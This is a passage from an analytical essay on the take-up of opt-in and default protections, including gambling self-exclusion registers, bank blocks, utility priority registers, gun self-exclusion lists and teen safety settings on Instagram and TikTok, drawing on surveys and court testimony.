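These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the change Gamstop caused. Ipsos had no comparison group of similar gamblers who hadn't registered. People tend to sign up when things are going badly and they have decided to change, so some would have cut down anyway. Only 2.7% of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who had relapsed may have been less willing to reply. The registrants had also chosen to be blocked, so their results don't show what would happen if a company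 imposed the same block on Colin before he wanted it. He might try harder to get round it.

In the Ipsos survey, 8% of respondents said they had used unlicensed or illegal gambling sites. If the same were true of everyone with an active exclusion today, that would be about 49,000 people. Deal Me Out ran a much smaller survey of 100 people who had used the black market and had experience of gambling addiction, and 67% of them had used it to get round Gamstop. Gamstop compares the findings in its newsletter and prefers its own larger sample, but the two percentages measure different things. Even if most addicted gamblers on unlicensed sites are there to get round Gamstop, most people registered with Gamstop may not use those sites.

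Unlicensed sites also target these customers, and many advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos", according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market*. Anyone who searches for a way round the block is likely to be someone it was meant to protect.

Since 25% of respondents still gambled online and only 8% admitted using unlicensed sites, most of those still gambling online must have done so on other sites. Some people's exclusions may have ended, and others may have borrowed an account. The scheme also has gaps. *Coroner Flags GamStop's Exemption for National Lottery Draws After a Gambling-Related Death* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a senior coroner's warning to the Gambling Commission that people on Gamstop can still enter National Lottery draws online.

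### Bank blocks and blocking software

A bank block works on the payment instead of the gambling account. Card networks give each type of business a merchant category code. When a customer switches the block on, usually in the bank's app, the bank declines card payments to businesses with a gambling code. The block covers betting shops, casinos and websites, whether or not they have a British licence. It fails if a gambling company uses the wrong code, and it cannot stop the customer from paying in cash or cryptocurrency.

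The block has no fixed term, but most banks make customers wait 48 or 72 hours after switching it off before a gambling payment can go through. This delay is much weaker than a five-year exclusion, though it would outlast an impulse at one in the morning. Colin would have to switch the block on for each of his cards. His sister could not do it for him unless she held power of attorney, and joint account holders must each block their own card.

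Software such as Gamban adds a block on the device that covers gambling sites worldwide. TalkBanStop (2026), an evaluation of a partnership that combines Gamban, Gamstop and a telephone helpline, found that 68% of users thought it "much easier" to cut down on gambling with more than one of these tools. That figure comes from an online session with 55 people recruited through Gamban and the charity that runs the helpline, so people who had tried one tool and given up were unlikely to be included. Still, combining the tools makes sense because each can cover a gap that another leaves.

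### Registers in Australia, Sweden and Estonia

Australia's self-exclusion register, BetStop, opened in August 2023 and covers all licensed online and phone betting. *BetStop* statistics from ACMA, the communications regulator, show that 65,430 people had registered by the end of June 2026. Of these, 40,160 still had an active exclusion, and the other 39% had completed their term or cancelled early.

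People stay registered with Gamstop for much longer than with BetStop. At the end of 2024, more than six years after Gamstop opened, only 12% of all registrants had left. BetStop's minimum term is three months, and people who choose a longer one can cancel it after three months. Gamstop's minimum term is six months, nobody can cancel early, and the exclusion continues after the term ends unless the person asks to end it. These rules probably explain much of the difference, although the people who sign up may also differ.

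BetStop has about one-sixth as many active exclusions per head as Gamstop. It is newer and covers a narrower range of gambling, because Australia does not license online casinos. Many people also haven't heard of it. *Only 26.5% of Australians Know BetStop Exists, Consumer Advocate's Report Says* (Tupikova, 2026) reports awareness of 26.5%, which would keep take-up low even if everyone who knew about BetStop and needed it signed up.

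In BetStop's first six months, betting companies made more than 8 billion checks against the register, at an average of three milliseconds each, according to the Australian Department of Social Services. A register based on self-declaration can therefore still involve checking every customer, including those who have declared nothing. But the checks show only whether someone has signed up, and they do not require a company to study how anyone bets.

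They also work only if the company supplies the right details. *ACMA Finds Palmerbet Took 312 Bets From a BetStop-Registered Customer* (Tupikova, 2026) describes how the bookmaker Palmerbet kept a self-excluded customer's account open for 17 months and accepted 312 bets in the last three of those months. The customer had done everything the scheme asked. *BetStop failures put Palmerbet’s self exclusion controls under scrutiny* (Evans, 2026) attributes the problem to inaccurate personal information from Palmerbet. The regulator accepted a formal undertaking from the company and did not fine it.

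Sweden's Spelpaus, which opened in 2019, also lets people block themselves from every licensed site with a single sign-up. CasinoCanada's *Canadians Who Self-Exclude From Gambling Can Still Bet Across the Border* (2026) contrasts it with Canada, where an exclusion in one province has no effect in the next. Swedes can still find unlicensed sites, however. In a 2020 survey of Swedish online gamblers by Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff, 38% of those who had used Spelpaus said they had gambled despite it. That is far above the 8% in the Gamstop evaluation, but the surveys differ. A survey of online gamblers tends to miss people whom Spelpaus has stopped for good, and the Swedish question covered any gambling during an exclusion, not only on unlicensed sites.

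Estonia does more to discourage evasion. If a company lets someone on the national list play, it must refund any losses, and the player must hand back any winnings. Nearly 21,000 people are on the list, about 1.5% of the population, which is a higher share than Gamstop's. They stay on it until they apply to leave. ERR News' *Gambling restriction list nears 21,000 as Estonia plans law review* reports that officials are studying whether relatives or courts should be able to add someone, because addicted gamblers often don't want to add themselves.

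### The Priority Services Register

Unlike Gamstop, which bars the people who join it from licensed gambling sites, the Priority Services Register only offers help, such as bills in an accessible format, meter readings, or water deliveries when the supply fails. The register is free, and customers can stay on it as long as they qualify. Each energy and water company keeps its own list.

*Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that 34% of energy customers were on a priority service register in 2024-25, up from 16% in 2016-17. The share of households on water companies' registers rose from 2% in 2019-20 to 13% in 2024-25.

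The take-up rate depends on how many households are eligible, and the regulators' estimates differ. Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, thinks 52% of households may be eligible. Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimates that 40% of households might be eligible for support but have not signed up. Adding the 34% already on the energy registers would bring the eligible share to 74%.

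| Register | Customers registered | Take-up if 52% are eligible | Take-up if 74% are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 34% | 65% | 46% |
| Water | 13% | 25% | 18% |

The 13% figure applies only to water, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Water, energy and broadband regulators fail to do enough for vulnerable people* (2026), which summarises a report by MPs, gives it for energy and water together. Using it for both would make the energy registers look much less successful than they are.

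In January 2017, Ofgem began requiring energy companies to identify eligible customers and promote the register to them. Registration rose to about 25% by 2019-20, which suggests that the rule helped. It then stayed almost level until 2022-23 and rose to more than 30% the following year, for reasons that are less clear. Water registrations have grown by two or three percentage points a year, with no obvious change after Ofwat told companies in December 2023 to raise awareness of extra help.

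The energy figures therefore don't measure how many people come forward unprompted. When a company asks a customer about her health during a phone call and then offers to register her, she doesn't have to start the process herself. This may be why take-up is much higher than in schemes that wait for an application. The approach is also close to what Tronto wanted from institutions, because the company has to notice a possible need and the customer can still say no.

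Better data sharing could protect more people even if no one new declared a need. A pilot led by Northumbrian Water compared records for 1.3 million registered customers and found 350,000 who were missing from at least one company's register, and another 110,000 whose needs the companies had recorded inconsistently. More than a quarter of these customers had already asked for help, but some of the companies serving them didn't know.

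Energy and water companies can now share some of this information through the electricity network operators, but up to half of the records they share do not match. Customers who change supplier or move to another area may have to register again. In May 2024, the government promised a "Share Once Support Register" to combine the lists, but the National Audit Office found limited progress. The Public Accounts Committee called in September 2026 for a single central register and a "tell us once" approach. Ofgem's chief executive had earlier proposed a similar system, in which agencies would share the information with the customer's permission (*Big Issue*, "Vulnerable people face 'mental distress' to get on the priority services register").

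Higher registration can also make a register less useful. A household can qualify under any of 30 "needs codes", including some for health conditions and young children. Ofgem has warned that such broad eligibility could dilute the register's main purpose of keeping people safe. If the water fails and three-quarters of households are on the list, the company still has to decide who gets the first delivery. The codes also record people's characteristics rather than their needs. For example, blind and deaf customers need different help following the news during a power cut. Companies could offer clear bills and easy telephone contact to everyone and keep the register for people with more specific needs.

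Take-up can be low even when signing up would save people money. Fewer than 9% of eligible broadband customers are on a social tariff, a cheaper deal for people on low incomes, although one large provider's customers could save between £60 and £144 a year. Only 34% of eligible customers know these tariffs exist. The Public Accounts Committee wants discounted tariffs to become the default for the most financially vulnerable customers, which would be a group default.

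### Lists for barring oneself from buying guns

Several American states, beginning with Washington in 2019, let people put themselves on a list that stops them from buying a gun. The aim is mainly to prevent suicide. Someone who is well can register in case of a later crisis, and if they then try to buy a gun from a dealer, the background check will block the sale. In Washington, a person can ask to come off the list after seven days.

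In a study published in 2017, the law professor Fredrick Vars and colleagues asked 200 psychiatric patients in Alabama whether they would sign up, and 46% said they would. Few people have actually registered, with early counts in the dozens at most. The patients were answering a researcher's question about a list that did not yet exist, whereas a Washington resident has to hear about the real one, obtain a form and file it with a court clerk. Stated willingness is therefore a poor forecast of take-up, though the gap doesn't prove that the 46% were insincere.

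### Marketing to people on a register

A list of people who have trouble controlling their gambling would be valuable to an unscrupulous casino, but gambling companies can also reach these people without a stolen register. Some have contacted them through carelessness. In 2018, the Gambling Commission fined Sky Bet £1 million, partly because about 50,000 customers who had excluded themselves from its site still received marketing. "Non-Gamstop" casinos run advertisements that attract excluded gamblers who are searching for somewhere to play.

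People are also exposed when their self-exclusion ends, because a company that notices could offer them a free bet to return. From January 2027, Australian law will ban companies from sending such offers directly to anyone who left BetStop within the previous three months, according to Young Witness' *Gambling reform passes to protect the vulnerable*. Illinois regulators have proposed a ban on targeted marketing that would last at least 12 months. Both rules limit how a company may use what it learned from someone's request for protection, much as Peppet recommended for other kinds of personal information.

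## Usage records: parental controls and teen safety settings

Gamstop, BetStop and the energy registers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the sign-up process affects take-up. Instagram and TikTok allow a closer comparison, because each has offered some protective tools that teenagers had to switch on and others that were on by default. Most of the figures come from lawsuits against the two companies, so they are largely ones that the companies' opponents chose to publicise.

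### Take a Break and Quiet Mode

Meta introduced Take a Break on Instagram in December 2021. Teenagers who switched it on chose how long to scroll before the app suggested a pause. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, followed in 2023 and was also opt-in.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, testified in August 2026 that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's tools against excessive use, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. One of his first tasks on the team was to measure how many teenagers used Take a Break. He was testifying in Oakland, California, in a trial brought by four US states against Meta over alleged harm to children. Internal documents shown at the trial put adoption at 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode (SBS's *Meta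 touted its teen safety tool*).

The 1.8% is about nine times Volichenko's figure, probably because the two count different things. The Next Web describes 0.165%, one of his team's results, as the share of teenage users who switched the tool on and then took the break. The 1.8% seems to include everyone who had the tool on. If both figures applied to the same period, only about one in 11 teenagers with the tool on took a break. But the documents may describe a different period, and Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* gives 0.165% as the share who merely enabled the tool. Take-up was below 2% on either measure.

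Meta had publicised a much larger number when Take a Break launched. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. Both figures can be true. If 1.8% of 100,000 teenagers switch the tool on, that is 1,800 teenagers, and if 90% of them keep it, 1,620 still have it. The 90% suggests that most people who tried the reminders found them tolerable, but it doesn't cover the other 98,200, who never switched them on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the low take-up and that parents could not have known about it.

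His explanation was that "most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post (2026)). He may be partly right. Quiet Mode was also opt-in, yet nearly five times as many teenagers used it, so adoption depends on a tool's appeal as well as its default setting. But many teenagers did want help of some kind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation in which 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Even if everyone who adopted Take a Break came from that group, the tool reached only about 3% of it.

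### Why Take a Break stayed opt-in

Volichenko's team wanted Instagram to switch its safety tools on by default. The team believed that managers would never agree to this for all teenagers, so it proposed the change only for the youngest users, when they joined at 13. According to MLex (2026), the managers refused even that. Volichenko testified that the managers feared large declines in the "core metrics", which track how often and how long people use Instagram, and did not want to explain such declines to their superiors.

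The refusal is indirect evidence that a default would have changed behaviour, since a prompt that everyone ignored would not have hurt Meta. But the managers were relying on a forecast that may have been too pessimistic. Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, confirmed part of the account, conceding that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they were not on by default.

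Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed with Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, that two in 1,000 still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers. That total would require at least 100 million teenage users a week, which is plausible worldwide. Volichenko also accepted that the tool would not suit everyone. A teenager who opens Instagram 50 times a day for two minutes may have a serious problem and never trigger a reminder.

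Stekloff then asked whether a company communication about the tool had been a sham. Volichenko replied that it was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, though he thought the goal too modest. This seems to conflict with Novaknown's *Instagram's Teen 'Break' Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026), which draws on a report by an expert for the plaintiffs. According to the article, Meta cut its target for teenage take-up in the first half of 2022 from 0.6% to 0.25%, and still reached only 0.18%. Volichenko and the expert may have been referring to different goals.

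Volichenko testified under subpoena and without pay, but he was unhappy when he left Meta. He said his manager had told him not to worry about low adoption, because the team existed partly to protect the company against future lawsuits. The court never ruled on his evidence. Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

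### TikTok's opt-in and default tools

TikTok's records cover both opt-in and default tools over the same year. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects figures from internal documents and from reports by experts the plaintiffs hired. In 2023, TikTok made a 60-minute daily screen-time limit the default for under-18s. Users still had to turn on break prompts and sleep reminders themselves.

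| TikTok tool, January 2024 to January 2025 | Starting position | Share of users with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit reminder | On | 77% to 91% |
| Screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | Off | 0.7% to 1.8% |

Daily limits and breaks are different tools, so their default settings may not explain all of the 50-fold gap. But users' preferences alone are unlikely to explain it.

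Low take-up is partly due to people not knowing about the tools, but that probably doesn't explain most of it. TikTok found that 37% of users knew its screen-time tools existed. Assuming only those users turned on the break prompts, about 4% of them did so. By comparison, about a third of American parents who knew they had a V-chip had used it. Between 20% and 59% of users told TikTok they wanted more screen-time tools. One expert counted seven steps to change the settings, which may have been enough to deter users who only mildly wanted help.

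These records suggest that the worked comparison overestimated the reach of opt-in safeguards, at least for screen time. It assumed they would reach 10% of vulnerable people, but TikTok's opt-in tools reached less than 2% of users. The assumption that 70% to 80% of people keep a default is much closer to TikTok's figures. However, those figures cover all users, and the heaviest users may be the most likely to switch a limit off. TikTok acknowledged in one of its own documents that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time voluntarily, which is a reason not to rely on them to set up a limit or to obey one.

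### What the 97% measures

In September 2024 Meta began automatically placing under-18s in Teen Accounts, a default for the whole age group. According to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), these accounts are private, restrict who can message the teenager and filter sensitive posts. They also remind teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes a day and mute notifications from 10pm to 7am.

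Mosseri testified that Take a Break became a default at the same time, which made its earlier low take-up "entirely moot". The states' lawyer replied that Meta made the change only after the states sued in 2023. It is also unclear whether teenagers got the same tool. Meta's announcement does not name Take a Break. It lists the 60-minute reminder, which counts all use since morning, whereas Take a Break counted a single session. Critics who tested Instagram's safety tools in 2025 classed Take a Break as discontinued.

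In 2025 Meta reported that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds were staying within the Teen Account restrictions (WTOP, *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger*, 2025). Some of them probably approve of the restrictions. A 13-year-old may be glad that strangers can't message her, for example. Others will have kept the settings because they never looked at them.

The rules also make the default settings hard to change. A 14-year-old who wants notifications at 11pm needs a parent's permission, and to get it he must set up parental supervision, which lets the parent see whom he has messaged in the past seven days and cap his daily use. Many teenagers would accept muted notifications to avoid supervision.

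Few teenagers may have had a parent supervising their account. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that about 400,000 of its roughly 20 million teenage users in the US, or 2%, had accounts linked to their parents (Science News Explores, *U.S. lawmakers look for ways to protect kids on social media*). Linking is a weak form of third-party declaration because it depends on a parent who has the time and skill to set it up.

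If only 2% of Instagram's under-16s had a linked parent, the other 98% would be unable to loosen a setting. Meta could then report that about 97% had kept the defaults even if every teenager disliked them. Instagram's linking rate may well be higher, since Teen Accounts give teenagers a reason to ask a parent to link. If 30% had linked a parent and 3% had loosened a setting, then one in ten of those able to loosen a setting had done so, and the 97% would look more like acceptance. In court, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teenagers with parental controls turned on.

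Meta could separate these explanations with data it must already hold. Users aged 16 and 17 can normally change the settings without a parent, so the share who keep the defaults would show how much the permission rule matters. Distinguishing preference from inertia is harder, but Meta could ask a sample of older teenagers to choose each setting when they join (Sunstein's "active choosing") and see how many pick the protective one.

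The 97% also leaves out teenagers who have told Instagram they are adults. Meta at first required proof of age from teenagers who tried to use an account with an adult birthday. It dropped this requirement, which worked less well than hoped and locked out some parents who shared a device with their child. The group default then led Meta back to inferring who its users are, and it planned to test software that looks for teenagers among accounts with adult birthdays.

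### Whether the settings reduce harm

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the Oakland jury that Take a Break was "designed to fail". He objected that teenagers had to switch the tool on, which he compared to an airbag that drivers must activate on every trip, and that they could dismiss the prompt with a tap (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Turning the tool on by default solves only the first problem, because teenagers can still dismiss the prompt.

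TikTok's experience supports his second complaint. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that urged them to take a break. The daily limit was somewhat more effective. According to one of the plaintiffs' experts, TikTok's screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends in the company's tests. Users whom TikTok judged to be under 15 averaged about 104 minutes a day, so with a 10-minute cut a typical one would still have spent about 94 minutes on the app, despite the 60-minute limit.

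TikTok had also limited in advance how much the tools could reduce use. Chapman and Steinberg quote a senior executive who would accept a 5% drop in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, and 5% of that is about 12 minutes. A tool that got them off the app an hour earlier at night would have exceeded that limit. The small effects are therefore weak evidence of what a stronger default could do.

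Critics have tested whether Instagram's settings work as Meta describes them. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* tested 47 of Instagram's safety features between March and July 2025, using accounts set up for invented teenagers, parents and hostile strangers. It rated 30 (64%) as ineffective or no longer available, nine as helpful but limited, and eight as working as advertised. A filter for offensive words, on by default, let one test account tell another to kill herself. In March, adults could still message teenagers who did not follow them, although Meta had announced four years earlier that this would stop. Meta had fixed the problem by the summer.

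Meta disputed the findings. The groups behind the report campaign for tighter regulation, and Béjar helped design the tests before he became a witness for the states. The detailed failures matter more than the overall score, which weights trivial and important features equally. The message that got through the filter shows that a setting can be on, count towards the 97% and still fail. The tests can't measure how often this happens to real teenagers.

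In a survey by three other advocacy groups, nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had come across unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months (Alter, 2025, *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working*). Of those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% believed that some came from adults. Meta called the report "deeply subjective" and said that teenagers in Teen Accounts were seeing less sensitive content, receiving less unwanted contact and spending less time on Instagram at night.

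The survey and Meta's statement could both be right. If 80% of teenagers had these experiences before Teen Accounts and 60% have them now, the settings helped many teenagers but still left most exposed. The survey had no earlier figure for comparison, and Meta's statement gave no numbers.

A study by Meta, probably Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found no link between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use (The Express Tribune's *Meta's Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that Instagram targets kids* (2026)). This raises doubts about supervision but doesn't prove it useless. Parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, which would hide any benefit, and a teenager can use Instagram absent-mindedly without coming to harm. The study also found that teenagers with difficult lives more often used Instagram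 out of habit or without meaning to. If their parents are also less able to supervise them, a safeguard that depends on parents will miss many of the teenagers who need it most.

Muting notifications overnight may be the most promising of these defaults, because a tired teenager doesn't have to decide anything. According to an internal Instagram presentation, notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4am. Muting could prevent at most about a third of those sessions, and fewer if some teenagers would have opened the app anyway. Meta planned to move teenagers in the US, UK, Canada and Australia into Teen Accounts first, those in the European Union later in 2024, and the rest from January 2025. It should therefore be able to measure the effect by comparing night-time use in countries that already had the default with use in countries that did not yet have it.

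## Surveys and interviews: who does not declare, and why

Sign-up records show how many people sign up, but not why others don't. Colin might never have heard of Gamstop, or he might think he is only having a bad month. He might worry about his bank finding out, or be in no state to fill in a form on his worst nights. He might also have looked at deposit limits and decided against them. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so researchers have asked gamblers, bank customers and parents directly.

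### How many gamblers seek help

Estimates of how many people with gambling problems seek help depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as help. Bijker, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling*, pooled general-population surveys and estimated that 15% of people with problem gambling have used self-exclusion. Alma Economics' review of self-help, *Self-help strategies for reducing gambling harms* (2023), puts the share of people with harmful gambling who seek formal treatment at 5% to 12%.

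Two British surveys found much higher figures. GambleAware, a charity that relied on voluntary donations from the gambling industry, commissioned both. *Annual GB Treatment and Support Survey 2024*, by Gosschalk, Cotton and colleagues, surveyed 17,933 adults from the polling company YouGov's online panel. It counted talking to a friend or an employer as support, as well as seeing a doctor. *The role of self-directed tools and strategies in reducing gambling harm*, by the Behavioural Insights Team, reports a May 2025 survey of about 2,000 people who had gambled in the past year and wanted, or had once wanted, to cut down. The survey's list of tools ranged from self-exclusion to YouTube videos.

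| Risk level (score on the nine-question scale) | Have self-excluded (Bijker and colleagues) | Used any treatment, support or advice in the past year (Gosschalk and colleagues) | Used any tool in the past year, among people wanting to cut down (Behavioural Insights Team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 2) | 0.5% | 9% | 78% |
| Moderate (3 to 7) | 2.5% | 36% | 88% |
| Problem gambling (8 or more) | 15% | 68% | 95% |

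Use of help rises with risk in every column, but the last column is weak evidence about gamblers in general, because everyone in it had already thought about changing. The Behavioural Insights Team's *User Audit of Gambling Operator Websites* (2025) puts use of financial limits, the most popular type of tool on betting sites, at only 8%. Recruitment can also inflate the numbers. *Characteristics and Help-Seeking Behaviors of Internet Gamblers Based on Most Problematic Mode* found more help-seeking than the usual Australian estimate of about 10%, and suggested that its advertisements on gambling help sites might be one reason.

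Some groups seek help much less than others. Among people with any level of gambling problem in the YouGov sample, 44% of those aged 18 to 34 had used help in the past year, compared with 7% of those aged 55 and over. Younger people tend to have higher scores, which probably explains part of that gap. Women were somewhat less likely than men to have used help (27% against 33%), and people in manual occupations less likely than office workers and professionals (26% against 35%). In the Behavioural Insights Team's interviews, people who gambled in person found it harder to learn about support than those who gambled online.

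### Why gamblers stay silent

The Behavioural Insights Team also interviewed 30 people, most of them twice over two months, and eight of them kept a diary for a month. Only four of the 30 used no tool or strategy. The team had wanted more non-users, but several supposed non-users were managing their gambling informally, such as by leaving bank cards at home or avoiding the pub on match days, without thinking of it as a strategy.

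The survey asked people who hadn't used a tool why not, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not using the tool | Time, deposit or spend limits | Self-exclusion | Blocking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would not help | 29% | 29% | 27% |
| It is easy to bypass, or to gamble elsewhere | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Worry about how companies would use the data | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Did not know of it, or how to find or set it up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
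| Mainly gamble in person, where it is harder to use | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| Did not want others to judge them | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| Lack the digital skills | 13% | 12% | 14% |

Lack of knowledge explains only about a fifth of non-use here, and doubts about the tools are more common. That may not hold for gamblers in general, since Bijker and colleagues estimate that only 11% of people who gamble know about self-exclusion. The figures for limits come from only 200 answers, although more than 1,000 respondents hadn't used a limit. An online survey will miss most people who lack digital skills, so the figure in the last row is probably too low.

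People may also know a service's name without knowing what it does. In a survey of 1,263 British adults in GamCare's *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026), 64% said they had heard of the National Gambling Helpline and 32% of TalkBanStop. Only about one in five understood that TalkBanStop combines three services. GamCare, which runs the helpline, accepts that true awareness is probably lower than these figures.

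Many gamblers don't think the offer is meant for them. Among people in the YouGov survey who had some level of problem but wanted no help, 39% said they did not consider their gambling a problem. In the highest-risk group, 44% believed that gambling had improved their finances over the previous three months, and only 23% believed it had made them worse. Some may have come out ahead over that period, but it is unlikely that so many did. The Behavioural Insights Team's interviewees often saw tools as meant for people in serious trouble, and some feared that a limit would make them miss a big win.

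Shame matters more at higher levels of risk. Among people scoring 8 or more, stigma was the most common reason given for not wanting help, although only 24% mentioned it. In an earlier Ipsos survey of 4,207 adults, 64% of those with gambling problems had never spoken to anyone about them (Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware finds that British players hide gambling problems*). People who had opened up generally felt better and often wished they had done so sooner (Ipsos, 2023). But they had chosen when to speak and to whom, so others might have a worse experience.

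Secrecy also weakens third-party declaration, because relatives such as Colin's sister cannot report a problem they don't know about. Two-thirds of the Behavioural Insights Team's respondents did not talk to family or friends about their gambling. Of these, 32% preferred to deal with it alone, 29% feared criticism and 28% did not want to worry anyone.

The surveys reveal least about people who are too ill to act or are controlled by someone else. Neither situation is among the reasons in the table. The Behavioural Insights Team's final report on the same project describes "hot states", in which the urge to gamble overwhelms a person's intentions, often alongside mental health problems. Some interviewees could not use telephone support because their families might overhear. People in a crisis, or whose partners check their phones, are also unlikely to agree to two hour-long interviews. The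 percentages above do not show how large this group is.

### What people tell their bank

In the FCA's Financial Lives survey, 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in May 2024, down from 52% two years earlier (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025)). Only about 40% of vulnerable customers had told their bank or insurer about their needs (Jones's *Just 4 in 10 vulnerable customers disclose needs to financial providers* (2025)). Of those who had, 74% said staff asked the right questions and 58% said the company took action to support them. This means about 23% of all vulnerable customers both disclosed their needs and said the company acted. Some of the rest will have needed no support, since a person can have a long-term illness and no trouble with their bank.

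Other research also suggests that telling the company often helps. A survey for the review site Smart Money People included 1,000 people who had been in vulnerable circumstances in the past five years. Of those who had told a provider, 52% said it treated them better afterwards, according to The Independent. But people may be more willing to tell a company that already treats them well, which would make disclosure look more useful than it is.

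The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), based on a survey of 1,500 adults and 20 interviews, identifies two obstacles to declaring a vulnerability. Customers don't know what help companies offer, and some fear they will get a worse deal. A quarter of vulnerable customers also felt uncomfortable explaining their situation (Financial Planning Today).

The fear of a worse deal has some basis. In the FCA's review, vulnerable people were more likely than others to say that a provider had refused them a product they thought suitable, especially if they had several characteristics of vulnerability. This doesn't show that disclosure caused the refusals, because low income or missed payments could have caused them instead. But a customer whom lenders have turned down has reason to be careful about what she tells the next one. The FCA wants companies to explain the benefits of disclosure and correct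 the impression that it leads to worse service. A binding promise not to use the information against the customer would be more persuasive, though lenders may need some of it to judge whether she can afford a loan.

People can also declare too little. The FCA's researchers found that companies could provide the right support as long as they knew a customer's full circumstances. In some of the interviews, one problem had caused the person's others, as when illness stops someone working and she falls into debt. If she mentions only the missed payments, the company may offer a repayment plan that assumes she will soon be earning again.

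### Why parents leave controls off

Parents decide on a child's behalf, so their reasons differ. In early 2025, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 American parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 for the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit group. MadeForMums (2025) reports that about half of the parents used parental controls on their child's tablet (51%) or smartphone (47%). Fewer used them on laptops (43%), smart TVs (38%) and games consoles (35%). Alanna Powers, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that many parents find the controls "intimidating". Having to set up each device separately probably makes this worse.

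Other parents may rely on rules or monitoring instead of parental controls. A survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 29% of parents used no parental controls but 92% had rules about online safety, so at least 21% had rules without controls. It also found that 68% monitored what their children did online and 46% believed that their children could look after themselves there. Trusting a sensible 15-year-old and talking to her often may be a better choice than installing a filter and forgetting about it. In FOSI's survey, 89% of children said they would feel comfortable turning to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe.

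Trust is a weaker reason when parents don't know what their children are doing. FOSI (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia. Only 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, but 38% of children said they had. If the children answered truthfully, at least 29% of those who had used it had a parent who didn't report it. The gap was smaller for scrolling social media, which 46% of parents and 54% of children reported.

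FOSI's *Connected and Protected* (2025) also found that parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to have installed controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, or stricter parents may both install controls and limit screen time. Either way, children without controls seem to spend more time on screens.

### Children who give a false age

A child who gives an adult age is declaring that she doesn't need protection, which takes her out of a group default such as Instagram's Teen Accounts. She may have lied years earlier and forgotten. If she was eight and claimed to be 13 to join, her account will list her age as 18 when she is 13.

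Parents may sometimes help without realising. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 83% of parents knew that most platforms have a minimum age, but only 38% correctly gave it as 13 (South West Londoner).

Ofcom also tracked false ages through a repeated survey about the ten apps and sites that children aged 8 to 17 used most. *Children's online user ages Wave 4 technical report* separates three groups: children under 13 with a stated age of at least 13, those under 16 with a stated age of at least 16, and those under 18 with a stated age of at least 18. The distinction is useful because some services open features such as direct messaging, or allow adult content, once the account's stated age reaches 16 or 18. A nine-year-old who claims to be 18 therefore gets none of the protections for teenagers, some of which may still apply to one who claims to be 13.

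Ofcom ended the series after the fourth wave because new child-protection codes and other changes online had made the method unworkable, according to its *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* notice. This is a bad time to lose the data because the UK is preparing to ban under-16s from social media, and a 14-year-old who would lose her account has more reason to lie about her age than one who would lose only some features.

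Stronger age checks could make it harder for children to lie about their age. Among children asked for proof of age, the share who met a "highly effective" check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*. More than half still met a weaker check, and the figures exclude children who were not asked.

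### When non-use is a considered choice

Many gamblers, such as those who buy a lottery ticket every Saturday, clearly lose nothing by ignoring deposit limits. In the YouGov survey, 62% of the people who did not want to cut down said they didn't gamble much.

The answers of the highest-risk gamblers are harder to interpret. About a third of those scoring 8 or more did not want to cut down, but only 20% of that group said they didn't gamble much, and only 12% said gambling did them no harm. So most were not defending their choice by denying the problem. They may have decided that the enjoyment is worth the harm, as Sunstein's argument for respecting people's choices allows, or addiction may have shaped their preference. One way to tell would be to ask the same person several times, including on a calm day well after a loss. If Colin refuses a limit at noon on Sunday as firmly as he did at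 one in the morning, his refusal deserves more weight.

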